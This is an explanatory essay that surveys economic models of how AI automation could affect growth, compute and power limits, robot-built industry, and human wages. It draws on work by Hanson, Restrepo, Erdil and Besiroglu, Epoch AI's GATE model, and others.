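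Electricity is a small part of the cost but could become a hard limit. AI already draws tens of gigawatts, about as much as New York state, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. This has not stopped construction so far. Epoch AI found that the record for the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* assumes that compute for running models could grow 2.5-fold a year for a decade, or about 10,000-fold. OpenAI's compute has lately grown about fourfold a year while its power use has grown threefold. If compute per watt kept improving at that pace, a 10,000-fold increase in compute would still need over 500 times as much power. That is more than ten thousand gigawatts, roughly three times what the world's power stations now produce. Either efficiency would have to improve much faster or the energy industry would have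 to grow enormously.

Finance could also limit how fast compute grows. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that capital spending by five big cloud companies would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Its August case study of Anthropic nevertheless found that finance was unlikely to be the immediate limit for leading AI companies. If compute grows 2.5-fold a year and a dollar buys 1.35 times as much of it each year, spending has to rise about 85% a year. An industry that spends $500 billion this year would be spending nearly $11 trillion in five years, or about a third of what the US economy now produces. Investors would put up such sums only if AI workers were already earning a great deal.

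It is uncertain whether they will. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) found that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. But Li and Bye note that even if leading AI companies' revenue keeps growing fivefold a year, it would reach only about $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027. That is well below the $2.6 trillion or more their estimate implies, so today's shortage could turn into a glut.

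### Robots and factories that build more of themselves

These limits look less permanent if AI can also do the work of building chip plants, power stations and mines. Binder (2026) argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that an AI able to do every remote job could also control a robot, and that machines are already physically capable of much industrial work. People have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, which suggests that robots have mostly lacked a competent operator. The argument is convincing for excavators and factory arms but less certain for delicate manual work, where today's robots have got as far as folding laundry and assembling cardboard boxes.

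Robots could pay for themselves quickly. In Binder's example, a $30,000 robot replaces a worker who costs $30 an hour, so it recovers its price after 1,000 hours. That takes six weeks if the robot works around the clock, or 25 weeks if there is only enough work for 40 hours a week. Neither figure includes repairs, electricity or the computing that controls the robot, but even at three times the cost, the robot would pay for itself within a year and a half.

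The larger question is how quickly robots and factories could produce more robots and factories. A hypothetical automated complex of mines, power stations, chip plants and robot factories is worth $100 billion. After replacing whatever wears out, it produces $70 billion of new machinery a year and uses all of it to expand. If the new machinery could start work at once, the complex would double in ln 2 / 0.7 years, or about 12 months.

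Construction takes time, however, so the machinery that starts work today is what a smaller complex produced some time ago. If r is the yearly reinvestment as a fraction of the complex's value (0.7 here) and T is the delay in years, the growth rate g satisfies:

g = r × e^(−gT)

The doubling time is ln 2 / g. The table also includes the case where half the output goes to consumers, which cuts r to 0.35.

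| Construction delay | Doubling time, all reinvested | Doubling time, half reinvested |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 24 months |
| One year | 19 months | 31 months |
| Two years | 24 months | 37 months |

A two-year delay doesn't add two years to each doubling, because the complex keeps starting new projects while earlier ones are under construction.

Binder's own estimate uses the US government's 2017 input-output tables, which show what each of 402 industries buys from every other. Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. Binder calculated the fastest rate at which the industries could expand together if robots and chips did all the work. Output would double roughly every year, or in well under two years with construction delays. If the economy reinvested only half its output, doubling would take 20 months. Making robots and chips ten times more expensive hardly changed the result,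 because they are a small part of what such an economy produces.

New AI computing capacity already doubles faster than that, but chipmakers can still draw machines, workers and power from a much larger economy. Once AI used a large share of the world's industry, compute could grow only about as fast as industry, apart from gains from better designs. Estimates of how such growth would affect total output depend on which growth models economists use.

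The start would be slower. In Binder's model of the transition, overall production takes several years to double because there are few robots at first and the machine tools for making them are scarce. Electricity generation doubles in about four years and then again in another two. Prices of physical goods rise at first, and factories may hire more people during the boom.

Binder argues that even large increases in the cost of mining would do little to slow growth, because mining makes up only about 1% of output. Oil is the exception, since cheap reserves would run out once the economy had grown several times over. Replacing fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants would make the doubling time closer to two years than one. The argument is good for a general rise in the cost of materials, but weaker if a single material or component has no substitute. High-bandwidth memory,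 for example, is also a small part of the economy, and a shortage of it is now limiting the supply of AI chips.

The memory shortage also shows how slowly production can expand. Manufacturers have eager customers and every reason to build, but their new plants will not end the shortage in 2027. AI could speed up design and robots could work through the night, but some delays come from testing, permits and learning to run a new process. A few slow industries that everything else depends on could limit how fast the whole complex grows, and tables of average costs provide little information about how long each one takes to expand.

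Binder also thinks it would not matter much if a few tasks could be done only by people. If people still had to do one task in twenty, the workers freed from the other nineteen could take it on, and production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. This works only if most workers can learn the remaining task. If it needs specialists, such as the engineers who get a chip plant running, labour would run short much sooner.

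With such delays, a doubling time of several years seems more plausible for the first decade than one year. Even doubling every four years would mean growing about five times as fast as US output did between 1870 and 1984.

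## Growth models in which workers can be built like machines

In a growth model that Hanson wrote in 1998 and revised in 2001, people can invest their savings in building workers as well as machines. In his main example, the world economy doubles every 18 months instead of every 16 years. Most of this acceleration comes from an assumption about computer prices.

### Hanson's model

The production function resembles the grain formula, with computers as a separate input:

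Y = A × L^0.25 × K^0.5 × M^0.02

A is the general level of technology, L is labour, M is the ordinary computers that help people work, and K is all other capital, including education. Each exponent gives the percentage by which output rises when that input rises by 1%. The exponents add up to 0.77, so doubling all three inputs raises output by only about 70%. Hanson chose these diminishing returns to keep his estimates cautious. This is equivalent to assuming that the economy also depends on something in fixed supply, like land, with an exponent of 0.23.

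Labour is people plus machine workers. The number of people grows at a fixed 1.5% a year, while investors can build as many machine workers as they like. Hanson assumes that the price of machine workers falls as fast as that of ordinary computers, which halves every two years, a continuous rate of about 35% a year.

Anyone who buys a computer has to recover both the interest on the money and the computer's loss in value:

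yearly earnings needed = price × (interest rate + rate at which the price falls)

With interest at 5%, a machine that can do one person's job has to earn about 40% of its price each year. If it costs $1 million, it has to earn $400,000 a year, so nobody will build one to replace a worker who earns $50,000. Six years later, the same machine costs $125,000 and has to earn only $50,000 a year, so investors start building them.

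The growth rate comes from adding up the growth of the inputs, each weighted by its exponent. If output grows at rate g, other capital also grows at g. The stock of computers grows at g + 0.35, because the same share of income buys more of them each year. General technology adds 1% a year. While people do all the work:

g = 0.01 + 0.25 × 0.015 + 0.5g + 0.02(g + 0.35)

This gives 4.3% a year. Once investors are building machine workers, labour grows as fast as the stock of computers, so its exponent of 0.25 joins the computers' 0.02:

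g = 0.01 + 0.5g + 0.27(g + 0.35)

Now g is about 45%. The table adds two variations. In the third row, which is Hanson's model, people keep some jobs that machines can't take, with an exponent of 0.05. The last row is his model without the falling price of machine workers.

| | Growth a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| People do all the work | 4.3% | 16 years |
| Machines do all the work | 45% | 18 months |
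| Some jobs stay human | 31% | 27 months |
| Machines do all the work but never get cheaper | 7.4% | 9 years |

These are continuous rates, so 45% means that output rises by 57% over a full year.

The last row matters because many jobs require a body. Computation has kept getting cheaper at close to Hanson's pace. If a dollar buys 1.35 times as much computation each year, his formula still gives 40% growth. But motors, joints and batteries don't halve in price every two years. As a robot's computer gets cheaper, its body becomes most of its cost, and the price of the whole robot falls more slowly. Hanson's 45% growth rate therefore fits an economy of office work better than one that also has to build houses.

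The result is also sensitive to diminishing returns. When Hanson raised every exponent by 20%, bringing their sum to 0.92, the doubling time fell below six months. He assumed that new capital appears the moment someone pays for it, which leaves out the construction delays that would slow a real expansion.

In another variation, technology improves with accumulated production experience instead of at a fixed pace. If machines then take over less than 4% of labour's contribution, the doubling time drops from 16 years to 13 months, and if they take over slightly more, growth accelerates without limit. A result this sensitive to a small change is hard to treat as a forecast, and Hanson kept to the cautious version.

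### Falling wages and a growing population of machines

Once machines can do any job, no employer will pay a person more per year than it costs to own a machine for a year. In Hanson's model that cost halves every two years, so wages do too. In the earlier example of interchangeable workers and machines, the wage stayed at two tonnes of grain because the machines never got cheaper.

Output per worker falls at the same rate. Over ten years at 45%, output rises about 90-fold while the number of machine workers rises about 2,900-fold, so each worker produces and earns about 1/32 of what it did. Hanson calls this Malthusian, after Thomas Malthus, who argued that population tends to grow until most people can barely support themselves. A machine needs only hardware and power, so wages could fall well below what a person needs to live on.

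People could still become rich by owning capital. Suppose someone earns $50,000 in wages and $10,000 from investments. After ten years, the wages have fallen to about $1,600, but the investment income has grown to about $900,000 if this person still owns the same fraction of the world's capital. Someone who started with the same wages and no investments has only the $1,600. Hanson's point that human incomes can rise rapidly therefore depends on who owns the capital, and his model doesn't explain how ownership would change.

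The wage result is much more sensitive to assumptions than the growth result. If customers have a modest preference for some services to be provided by a person, as in the third row of the table, wages rise with output and the doubling time lengthens by only nine months. Labour's share of output falls by four fifths, but output per person then grows at about 30% a year, so wages make up the loss in under six years.

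In the simple model, machines become as good as people at every job at once. Hanson's second version instead ranks jobs by how large an advantage people have over computers. Computers take the jobs where that advantage is smallest and move up the ranking as they get cheaper. Each job makes the others more valuable, so a computer competes with the person whose job it takes and helps everyone else. The human wage is proportional to:

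share of jobs that people still do × output per person

When automation rises from 5% of jobs to 25%, the human share falls from 95% to 75%, and wages rise as long as output per person grows by more than 27%. But when automation rises from 25% to 75%, the human share falls by two thirds, and output per person has to triple to keep wages level.

Hanson gives an example in which people's advantage over computers is three times as large at the 75th percentile of the job ranking as at the 25th. Computers could then go from doing 25% of jobs to doing 75% in four years if output per person grew by 22% a year. Output per person would more than double, but by his formula wages would fall by a quarter. Wages could keep rising only if people's advantage grew without limit in the last few jobs.

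### When output depends only on capital

If machines do all the work, and land and other natural limits don't matter yet, the economy can be reduced to one line:

output = A × capital

A is now the yearly output from each dollar of capital, and capital includes the robots and chips that replace workers. Trammell and Korinek describe it as the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. Savers turn part of the output into new capital while some of the old capital wears out, so:

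growth = saving rate × A − depreciation

With a saving rate of 25% and depreciation of 5%, annual growth is about 3% if A is one third and 20% if A is 1. A fully automated economy could therefore grow about as slowly as today's.

Today's figures aren't enough to calculate A. *GATE* (2025), a paper by Epoch AI, puts world output at $110 trillion and the capital stock at $450 trillion, a ratio of about 0.24. But producing that output also takes 3.6 billion workers, and in an automated economy the capital stock would have to include whatever replaced them.

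The cost of a machine worker is a better starting point. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, used US figures for capital and the workforce to calculate how cheap a machine worker must be for output to grow by more than 30% a year:

cost per worker ≤ $150,000 × (saving rate)^(10/7)

If people save 20% of output, the limit is about $15,000. That happens to be what Erdil and Besiroglu estimated for enough hardware to match a brain doing 10^15 calculations a second. Their formula also gives the value of A for any cost:

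| Cost of a machine worker | A | Growth with 25% saving and 5% depreciation |
|---|---|---|
| $15,000 | 1.5 | 32.5% |
| $27,000 | 1 | 20% |
| $130,000 | 1/3 | 3% |

If a brain does 10^16 calculations a second, the hardware to match it costs $150,000 and growth is below 3%. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that fast growth looks unlikely in that case at the prices of the time, but they expect hardware to become 10 to 100 times cheaper over 10 to 20 years. They leave out the cost of robot bodies. They also report that investment delays reduce growth only slightly, which seems too optimistic. Under the delay formula used earlier for automated factories, two years of construction would cut growth from 30% to about 20%.

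Machine workers can be worth building long before they are cheap enough to cause fast growth. Trammell and Korinek, developing Hanson's idea, show that firms start building them once a dollar spent on a robot adds as much output as a dollar spent on equipment. Erdil and Besiroglu's figures put US capital at about $424,000 per worker, and the exponents in the production function at 0.7 for labour and 0.3 for capital. On these figures, a robot that could do any job and wore out no faster than other equipment would be worth building at any price below $424,000 × 0.7 / 0.3, or about $990,000. At prices between $130,000 and $990,000, firms would replace people with machines, but saving alone would produce growth of less than 3%.

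The ceiling of $990,000 also rises as workers become more productive and better paid. Trammell and Korinek conclude that machines able to do all work will eventually be profitable even if they never get cheaper. That is a good argument that full automation will come if such machines are possible, but it doesn't give a date or a growth rate.

Growth depends on saving as much as on A. Economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh published a widely used figure of 18% annual growth after full automation. Latham-Proença (2026), in *Catch-up growth after AI*, shows that it comes from an A of only 0.5, depreciation of 10% and saving of 56%. Households in Korinek and Suh's model save that much because capital earns high returns. If they saved 25%, the same economy would grow by 2.5% a year.

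It's unclear whether automation would lead people to save more. Trammell and Korinek note that people who live mainly off capital currently save more than people who live off wages, so automation could raise saving by shifting income to capital owners. But retired people who are spending their wealth also own a lot of capital.

Depreciation could also be higher than 5%. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, investors put about 70% of all capital into machine workers. If these machines lost a quarter of their value each year, as chips with a four-year life roughly would, average depreciation would be about 19%. With 25% saving and an A of 1, growth would then be 6% instead of 20%.

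Latham-Proença doesn't try to estimate A, because he knows of no credible figure for a capital stock made up of robots, data centres, power systems, factories and mines. The closest substitute is probably Binder's estimate for heavy industry, which implies about 70 cents of net new machinery a year for each dollar of capital. If owners reinvested a quarter of that, industry would grow by 17.5% a year and double in about four years.

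All of these rates are constant. If machines also become better at building machines, A rises and so does the growth rate. Trammell and Korinek describe robots that double their numbers in one year and triple them in the next. The model assumes this improvement without explaining its cause, which could be AI research.

### Land and other limits

In a 2026 review of these models in the *Annual Review of Economics*, Trammell and Korinek find that the outcome depends on whether the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour rises above 1. If it does, capital can drive growth without more workers, growth speeds up dramatically, and labour's share of income falls towards zero.

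Predictions about wages are much less certain. If machines are close but imperfect substitutes for people, wages can rise rapidly because abundant capital makes the remaining differences between people and machines valuable. But better robots can also draw investment away from the equipment that people use. In one of Trammell and Korinek's examples, with a capital exponent of one third, wages rise only if the technology that workers use improves more than half as fast as the robots do.

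A shortage of natural resources could hold back growth as well as wages. Suppose landowners and other resource owners always receive a fixed share of income, and everything else can be built. Steady growth is then:

growth = rate of technological progress / resource share

Natural resources now account for less than 5% of income. With a 5% share and technological progress of 1% a year, growth is 20% a year. Hanson's exponents imply a share of 23%, which gives growth of 4.3% if nothing else in his model gets cheaper. Different assumptions about this share can explain much of the gap between dramatic and mild forecasts.

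Resources' share of income may also change, because it stays fixed only if the elasticity of substitution between resources and everything else is exactly 1. If the elasticity is lower, the share rises as machines multiply, and growth eventually stops. Trammell and Korinek doubt that this will happen soon, because the resource share isn't noticeably rising and sunlight delivers over 5,000 times as much energy as people use. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that energy use could grow about 1,000-fold and built-up land nearly 100-fold.

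An economy growing by 30% a year would be 100 times larger in less than 18 years. On these figures, natural limits would probably not prevent a period of fast growth, but they could end one within a generation. Shortages of particular materials could cause trouble much earlier.

### When machines do only some of the work

Full automation may be a long way off or may never come, so it matters how much growth partial automation could produce. Erdil and Besiroglu consider an economy that needs many different tasks. Machines supply unlimited labour for some of them, and the workers they displace move to the rest. If f is the fraction of tasks that only people can do and e is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, output multiplies by:

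(1/f)^(1/(1 − e))

| Tasks automated | e = 0 | e = 0.5 | e = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 times | 2 times | 2.5 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times | 5.8 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times | about 350 times |

Even if no task can substitute for another, automating 90% of them multiplies output by ten, because displaced workers switch to the remaining tasks, as in Binder's example of people keeping one task in twenty. If they couldn't switch, the 2.5 in the table would fall to 1.7, and the whole first column would show no gain.

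Erdil and Besiroglu call this the weakest of their three arguments for fast growth. It depends on unlimited machine labour, but they estimated that all the world's computers in 2023 could run at most 100 million simulated workers. It also depends on timing, since a 100-fold gain means growth of 58% a year over ten years but 12% over forty.

The evidence for the values of e is also weak. They come from studies of how easily capital replaces labour across the whole economy, and nobody knows whether one task can replace another as easily. Past automation provides some evidence on bottleneck tasks, but it never involved a machine that could do most of them.

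A different objection is that more workers may just produce more of the same goods. When a population doubles, output may double without raising income per person. AI workers would have to produce things that the existing human population wants, and people want only a limited amount of some goods, such as food. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that raising everyone to the living standards of a country's richest residents would increase output by orders of magnitude without any new technology. This reply is convincing for housing, medicine and travel, but less convincing for goods that are valuable because few people can have them.

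Erdil and Besiroglu examined nine objections, including regulation, and found none likely to prevent growth above 30% a year. They still give only about even odds that widespread automation followed by such growth will happen this century, partly because the models have never been tested in conditions like these. Their stronger arguments are that machine workers could multiply quickly and that they could do research.

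### GATE and the cost of getting there

Most of these models assume that automation has already happened. Epoch AI's GATE model is also meant to estimate how quickly it would happen. In GATE, investment buys chips and better software, which increase the computation available to AI. Larger training runs let AI do more kinds of task, and the remaining computation runs digital workers on the tasks AI can already do. These workers raise output, which pays for more investment. As AI takes over the last tasks, growth comes to depend on capital alone.

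Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that growth in GATE can exceed 20% a year once AI has automated 30% of tasks. Growth above 30% a year requires automating roughly 50% to 70% of tasks. The table above helps explain why automating only 30% of tasks has such a large effect. GATE's standard elasticity between tasks is about 0.61, so unlimited labour on 30% of tasks could raise output about 2.5-fold if other capital kept up, which is equivalent to 20% growth a year for five years.

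These results also depend on displaced workers moving freely to other tasks. Potlogea and Ho ran a version in which workers could not switch tasks, investors were unsure how far automation would go, and AI companies captured only part of the value of their research. Growth was still 12% a year when AI had automated 40% of tasks, about as fast as the East Asian economies grew at their peak.

GATE leaves out some things that would slow growth. Its standard settings include no scarce land or resources, and it doesn't distinguish office work from physical work, so automating a physical job like plumbing only takes more computation. It also leaves out technological progress outside AI, which would speed growth up.

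The largest doubt about GATE concerns investment. The model assumes a single planner who knows how automation will unfold and invests to maximise people's long-run consumption. For 2025 that planner would have spent $25 trillion on AI, nearly a quarter of world output. *GATE* estimates actual spending on AI hardware at $200 billion a year, less than a hundredth as much. Making the planner uncertain and reducing the rewards for research lowers the ideal investment only to about 15% of world output.

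Potlogea and Ho think the gap may partly mean that the world is investing too little in AI. They also admit they can't fully explain it and that investors may see problems the model leaves out. The second explanation seems at least as likely, because a company can't count on collecting the value of full automation when it doesn't know whether its product will work, what rivals will charge or how governments will tax it.

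In the standard version of GATE, the world economy grows by 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho themselves call extremely unlikely. GATE is a poor guide to when growth might speed up because its planner invests so much so early. Its estimate of how much growth a given amount of automation would bring is more useful, but also assumes enormous investment in the chips to run the digital workers.

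## Models of what human labour would earn

In Hanson's simplest model, wages halve every two years once machines can do any job. Restrepo assumes equally capable machines but finds that people as a group would earn at least as much as before AI. Their pay would stop growing, though, and its share of income would fall to almost nothing. The models differ mainly in their assumptions about what else is scarce and how cheap AI workers are compared with the equipment that people use.

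### Wages measured in compute

In Restrepo's model, people and compute can each do any kind of work:

amount of work done = human labour + compute / α

Here α is the compute needed to match one unit of human work. This amount is finite for every task once AGI exists. Output depends on how much of each kind of work gets done, with constant returns to scale.

An example economy has 100 workers and two bottleneck tasks, accounting and repairs. Each unit of output needs one unit of accounting and one of repairs. AI needs 1 unit of compute to match a worker at accounting and 4 to match a worker at repairs. Before AI, half the workers do each task, output is 50 units, and each worker earns 0.5 units.

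Once compute is plentiful, making a unit of output with AI alone takes 5 units of compute, so each unit of compute is worth a fifth of a unit of output. A worker who does the accounts saves 1 unit of compute, worth 0.2. A worker who does repairs saves 4, worth 0.8. Everyone therefore moves to repairs, and the workforce counts as 400 extra units of compute:

output = (compute + 4 × 100) / 5

| Compute | Output | Wage | Total wages | Labour share |
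|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 0.5 | 50 | 100% |
| 600 | 200 | 0.8 | 80 | 40% |
| 10,000 | 2,080 | 0.8 | 80 | 3.8% |
| 1,000,000 | 200,080 | 0.8 | 80 | 0.04% |

The general proof works the same way. AI ends up doing some of every bottleneck task, because a task left entirely to people would stay the same size while everything else grew, and using compute for it would eventually become worthwhile. From then on, an hour of human work is interchangeable with a known amount of compute, so the two can be added together. With constant returns, output is proportional to the total.

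The wage can't rise above 0.8 because an employer could use 4 units of compute instead of hiring anyone who asked for 0.9. Total wages stay at 80 while output grows without limit, so labour's share tends to zero.

Restrepo applies the same cap to supplementary work, such as hospitality, that people may always do. People keep this work only because enough of them will do it for less than the compute would cost. A hotel receptionist might keep the job indefinitely without their wage growing with the economy.

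In Hanson's model, wages fall instead of levelling off partly because machine workers keep getting cheaper relative to everything else. Their relative price can't keep falling in Restrepo's model, where everything is made from compute and labour.

### A zone without AI

In the example, the wage rises from 0.5 to 0.8. Restrepo proves more generally that total wages can't end up below their level before AI. Suppose 10 of the 100 workers leave and go back to the old methods. They produce 5 units, and the AI economy loses the 8 units they were adding. If the wage had settled at 0.4, the AI economy would have lost only 4 units, so their departure would have raised total output. But competitive markets in this model already make output as large as possible, so the wage can't settle below 0.5.

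The result is about total wages, so an individual's wage can still fall. An accountant who couldn't learn to do repairs would earn 0.2, less than half the old wage.

The proof also assumes that the people who leave need nothing except their own labour. In reality they would need land and energy, and would have to outbid AI companies for both. Restrepo replies that wages and land rents added together would still rise. That would help a village that owned its fields, but not tenants. He also expects AI to expand the supply of land and energy. In *Discussion*, a response to his paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) are less confident, and point out that his results hold only if AI can replace materials, space and energy as well as labour.

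### How wages could fall below subsistence

In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, an essay for Epoch AI, Barnett (2025) guesses that wages have a 1 in 3 chance of falling too low to live on within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. Even if wages fell that far, Barnett is broadly optimistic that people could live comfortably on investments, state benefits and charity.

Wages could fall quickly if AI workers multiply faster than the equipment they work with. In the grain economy described earlier, 100 people and 100 machines produce 300 tonnes and the wage is two tonnes. If 700 AI workers join them and nobody builds more machines, output rises to 1,200 tonnes but the wage halves to one. The wage would return to two tonnes once there were 800 machines. Barnett notes that the world's stock of compute doubles every few years, whereas doubling the American railway network would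 be a monumental job, but thinks that faster innovation could keep wages up for many years.

He argues that innovation has to slow down in the long run. Productivity growth of just 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress stalls, more workers and machines on the same land mean lower wages, as they did before the Industrial Revolution. Wages couldn't stay below subsistence then because the workforce would have shrunk, but AI workers could keep multiplying.

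If the amount of land is fixed and land always receives 5% of income, a 1,000-fold rise in the numbers of both workers and machines lowers the wage to 1,000^(−0.05), or 71%, of its old level. Technological progress of 1% a year would make up this loss in 35 years. But rents rise about 700-fold, so an hour's pay rents only a thousandth as much land as before. People could still afford nearly as many manufactured goods, but they might be unable to afford food unless farmers learned to grow it on much less land.

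This supports Barnett's long-run worry better than his 20-year estimate. Even at 30% growth a year, a 1,000-fold expansion takes 26 years. A wage collapse by 2045 would probably have to come from AI workers outnumbering the equipment available to them.

### Cheap robots and expensive robots

Trammell finds that full automation could raise or lower wages, and that people with strong opinions often overlook the assumptions behind them. Trammell argues that people could earn high wages even if a robot could do the same job for a kilowatt-hour of electricity, because the kilowatt-hour would produce a lot of valuable goods and its owner could charge a high price for it. The common worry that no one would hire people is justified if land or something else prevents the whole economy from expanding. Barnett commented that his own conditions were almost exactly the same. Trammell considers constant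 returns a reasonable approximation for now because natural resources earn only a small share of income.

If people and machines remain even slightly different, wages can soar while labour's share collapses. One of Trammell's examples, with technology left out, is:

output = (√machines + √workers)²

In this model, machines can produce without any workers. With 100 workers and 100 machines, output is 400, the wage is 2 and labour's share of output is 50%. With the same 100 workers and a million machines, the wage rises to 101 and labour's share falls to 1%.

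If robots can replace people perfectly, the wage depends on what a robot costs compared with other equipment. In the grain economy, owners of capital keep building robots and machines in whatever proportion earns them most. The table shows the eventual wage at three robot prices, and "workers" in the table includes robots.

| Cost of a robot, in machines | Machines per worker | Wage (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
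| 16 | 8 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 1/4 | 1/8 | 1 |

Expensive robots aren't worth building until people already have plenty of machines, and by then the wage has doubled. If robots are cheap, the wage halves because the machines are spread thinly across people and robots.

On Erdil and Besiroglu's US figures, wages would stay the same if a robot cost about $990,000. Growth above 30% a year would require a price nearer $15,000, and at that price wages would fall by about 70% if technology did not improve. Technological progress of 1% a year would take over a century to make up the loss. Whether workers gain from cheap robots therefore depends heavily on whether AI also speeds up research.

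These robots lower wages even without a shortage of land. This seems to contradict Restrepo's proof but doesn't, because people in his model have no equipment to lose. *Automation only decreases wages if the economy becomes "decreasing returns to scale"* discusses a similar example, in which a fully automated sector can absorb unlimited capital. Wages there fall only when capital moves from workers to the automated sector, so workers would be far better off if they were separated from that sector. Someone who owned an average share of the capital would gain more from its higher returns than they lost in wages.

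### What comparative advantage guarantees

Suppose a robot can write 100 reports or clean 10 rooms in an hour, while a person can write one report or clean one room. The robot is better at both, but the person has a comparative advantage in cleaning, because the robot gives up 10 reports for each room it cleans and the person gives up only one.

While robots are scarce, people may do all the cleaning, and a cleaned room will trade for between 1 and 10 reports. Once there are enough robots that some of them clean too, it will trade for exactly 10. The table shows these values in money.

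| Price of an hour of robot time | Cost of a report | Cost of a room | Most a person can earn in an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $1 | $10 | $10 |
| $10 | 10 cents | $1 | $1 |
| $1 | 1 cent | 10 cents | 10 cents |

The person cleans rooms in every row, but the pay depends on the price of robot time. At any of these prices, an hour's pay buys 10 reports, so people can buy as much of what robots make as before. But if a day's food costs $5 because land is scarce, someone earning 10 cents an hour has to work 50 hours to buy it.

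The principle guarantees only that people do at least as well by trading as they would by making everything themselves. People without land or tools could make very little for themselves, so this guarantees them very little. Barnett makes the same point when he says that it is always possible to create a job for someone willing to work for almost nothing.

Comparative advantage doesn't keep any bottleneck task exclusively human. Restrepo notes that a huge country trading with a tiny one often produces both goods, because the tiny one can't supply enough of either. An AI economy trading with human workers would be like the huge country.

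*Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI* explains why the price of AI labour is hard to predict from experience. When the population grows, people find new things to do and labour keeps its value, but when demand for a manufactured product grows, factories expand and the price falls. AI labour is both labour and a manufactured product, so its price depends on whether new uses for it appear faster than new chips and robots. If both appear quickly, the economy could grow by far more than 100% a year. The essay's guess is that running a superhuman AI would eventually cost well under 10 cents an hour, compared with the $9 to $92 implied for the best agents in 2026.

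### Wages before full automation

Wages could rise for years before they fall. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, rank tasks by the amount of computation a machine needs to do them, and assume that machines automate the least demanding tasks first. Automating a task has two effects. It allows abundant capital to be used for that task, which raises output and wages, but it also pushes workers into the remaining tasks, which lowers wages. The first effect is stronger early on, and the second is stronger near the end of the ranking.

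Wages can rise with automation and then fall abruptly. In one example with ten units of capital per worker and tasks that are poor substitutes for one another, wages climb steeply until machines can do about 80% of tasks. Soon afterwards they fall by about 85%, and by the time machines can do 91% of tasks, a worker earns no more than a unit of capital does. Workers in that economy who looked only at past wages would see no sign of the fall until very late.

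Korinek and Suh simulate four futures. They base the timing of two on a 2023 estimate by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton that AGI might be 5 to 20 years away.

| Scenario | What machines take over | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year | They rise by about 2% a year, nearly in step with output |
| Baseline AGI | Every task within 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before the 20 years are up |
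| Aggressive AGI | Every task within 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, with some hard ones left over | They collapse, then start to grow again around year 9 |

In the last scenario, wages recover because people save enough to build the capital that makes their remaining work scarce again. If harder tasks never run out, Korinek and Suh's formulas give the rate of automation above which wages stop growing. With their figures, wages grow fastest, at 18% a year, when machines take over 9% of the remaining tasks each year. If machines take over more than 18% of the remaining tasks each year, labour is no longer scarce and wages stagnate.

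Those limits are high because the model's saving rate is very high. If households saved 25% of income, the upper limit would be only 2.5% of remaining tasks automated a year. In an economy with ordinary saving, wages could therefore fall at a much slower pace of automation than in the simulations.

Fixed resources make the outlook for wages worse. If minerals or land receive 10% of income, wages peak after about 10 years even under business as usual. Automating research improves the outlook and can make wages grow without limit. Korinek and Suh think both effects are likely to matter but leave a model that combines them to future work. They also consider a government that slows automation to maximise wage growth. It would start doing so in year 14 of the baseline AGI scenario, and wages would keep growing, but the economy would eventually forgo almost all the output it could have had.

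These simulations are not a reliable guide to how far wages would fall. Trammell notes that the model's wage after full automation comes from an arbitrary choice about how to extend today's production function to perfect substitution, and reports that Korinek agreed it had no particular justification. A different choice could give a much higher wage. The pattern of wages rising and then falling depends less on this choice than the final wage does.

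Further automation may still raise wages in rich countries. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, estimate that labour's share of income, which automation reduces, is above the level that would maximise wages in the United States and 11 other industrialised countries. They attribute 16% of US real wage growth between 1954 and 2019 to the fall in labour's share. These findings are encouraging for the next stage of automation, but they are based on an economy in which machines still needed people.

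Restrepo adds that the path depends on whether compute or algorithms are holding automation back. If the algorithms exist but chips are scarce, companies first automate the tasks that need the least compute. Pay for a particular skill may dip while AI takes over one of its tasks, but workers have time to move to other work, and total wages rise steadily.

If compute is plentiful but a lack of algorithms limits automation, each new algorithm can transform an occupation at once. Suppose the earlier economy has 10,000 units of compute but AI can do only the accounting. Compute is then almost free, all 100 workers do repairs, and each earns 1. When someone works out how to automate repairs, output jumps from 100 to 2,080 and the wage drops from 1 to 0.8, which is still more than the 0.5 workers earned before AI.

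That drop is relevant to Thompson and colleagues' main doubt about Restrepo's optimism. His proof compares full automation with an economy that has no compute, but today's workers may already earn a premium for tasks that machines can't do yet. Thompson and colleagues cite research showing that wages have fallen when automation took over the most expert parts of people's jobs.

They expect limited compute to hold back the automation of some tasks and limited algorithms to hold back others. They also cite an estimate that people will remain cheaper than computer vision for decades at many tasks it can already do, even if its costs halve every year. The cost of a given level of AI performance has lately fallen much faster than that, so people may not remain cheaper than AI for decades in office work.

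### Physical work

Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, is the observation that machines often struggle with tasks people find easy, such as walking across a cluttered room, but easily do tasks people find hard, such as long multiplication. Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, argues that this pattern could preserve labour's share of income. If some physical bottleneck can never be automated, and physical work always receives half of income, the people who do that work could keep half of income however large the economy becomes.

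Whether "never" is right matters a great deal. Restrepo's model already allows some tasks to need far more compute than others, and this only delays his result. Suppose matching a worker at repairs takes 4,000 units of compute instead of 4. Labour's share then falls to half when the economy has 400,000 units of compute instead of 400. If compute grows 2.5-fold a year, as it has recently, reaching that level takes only seven and a half years longer. In Bara's own example, physical work needs ten million times as much compute as mental work, which would add about 18 years.

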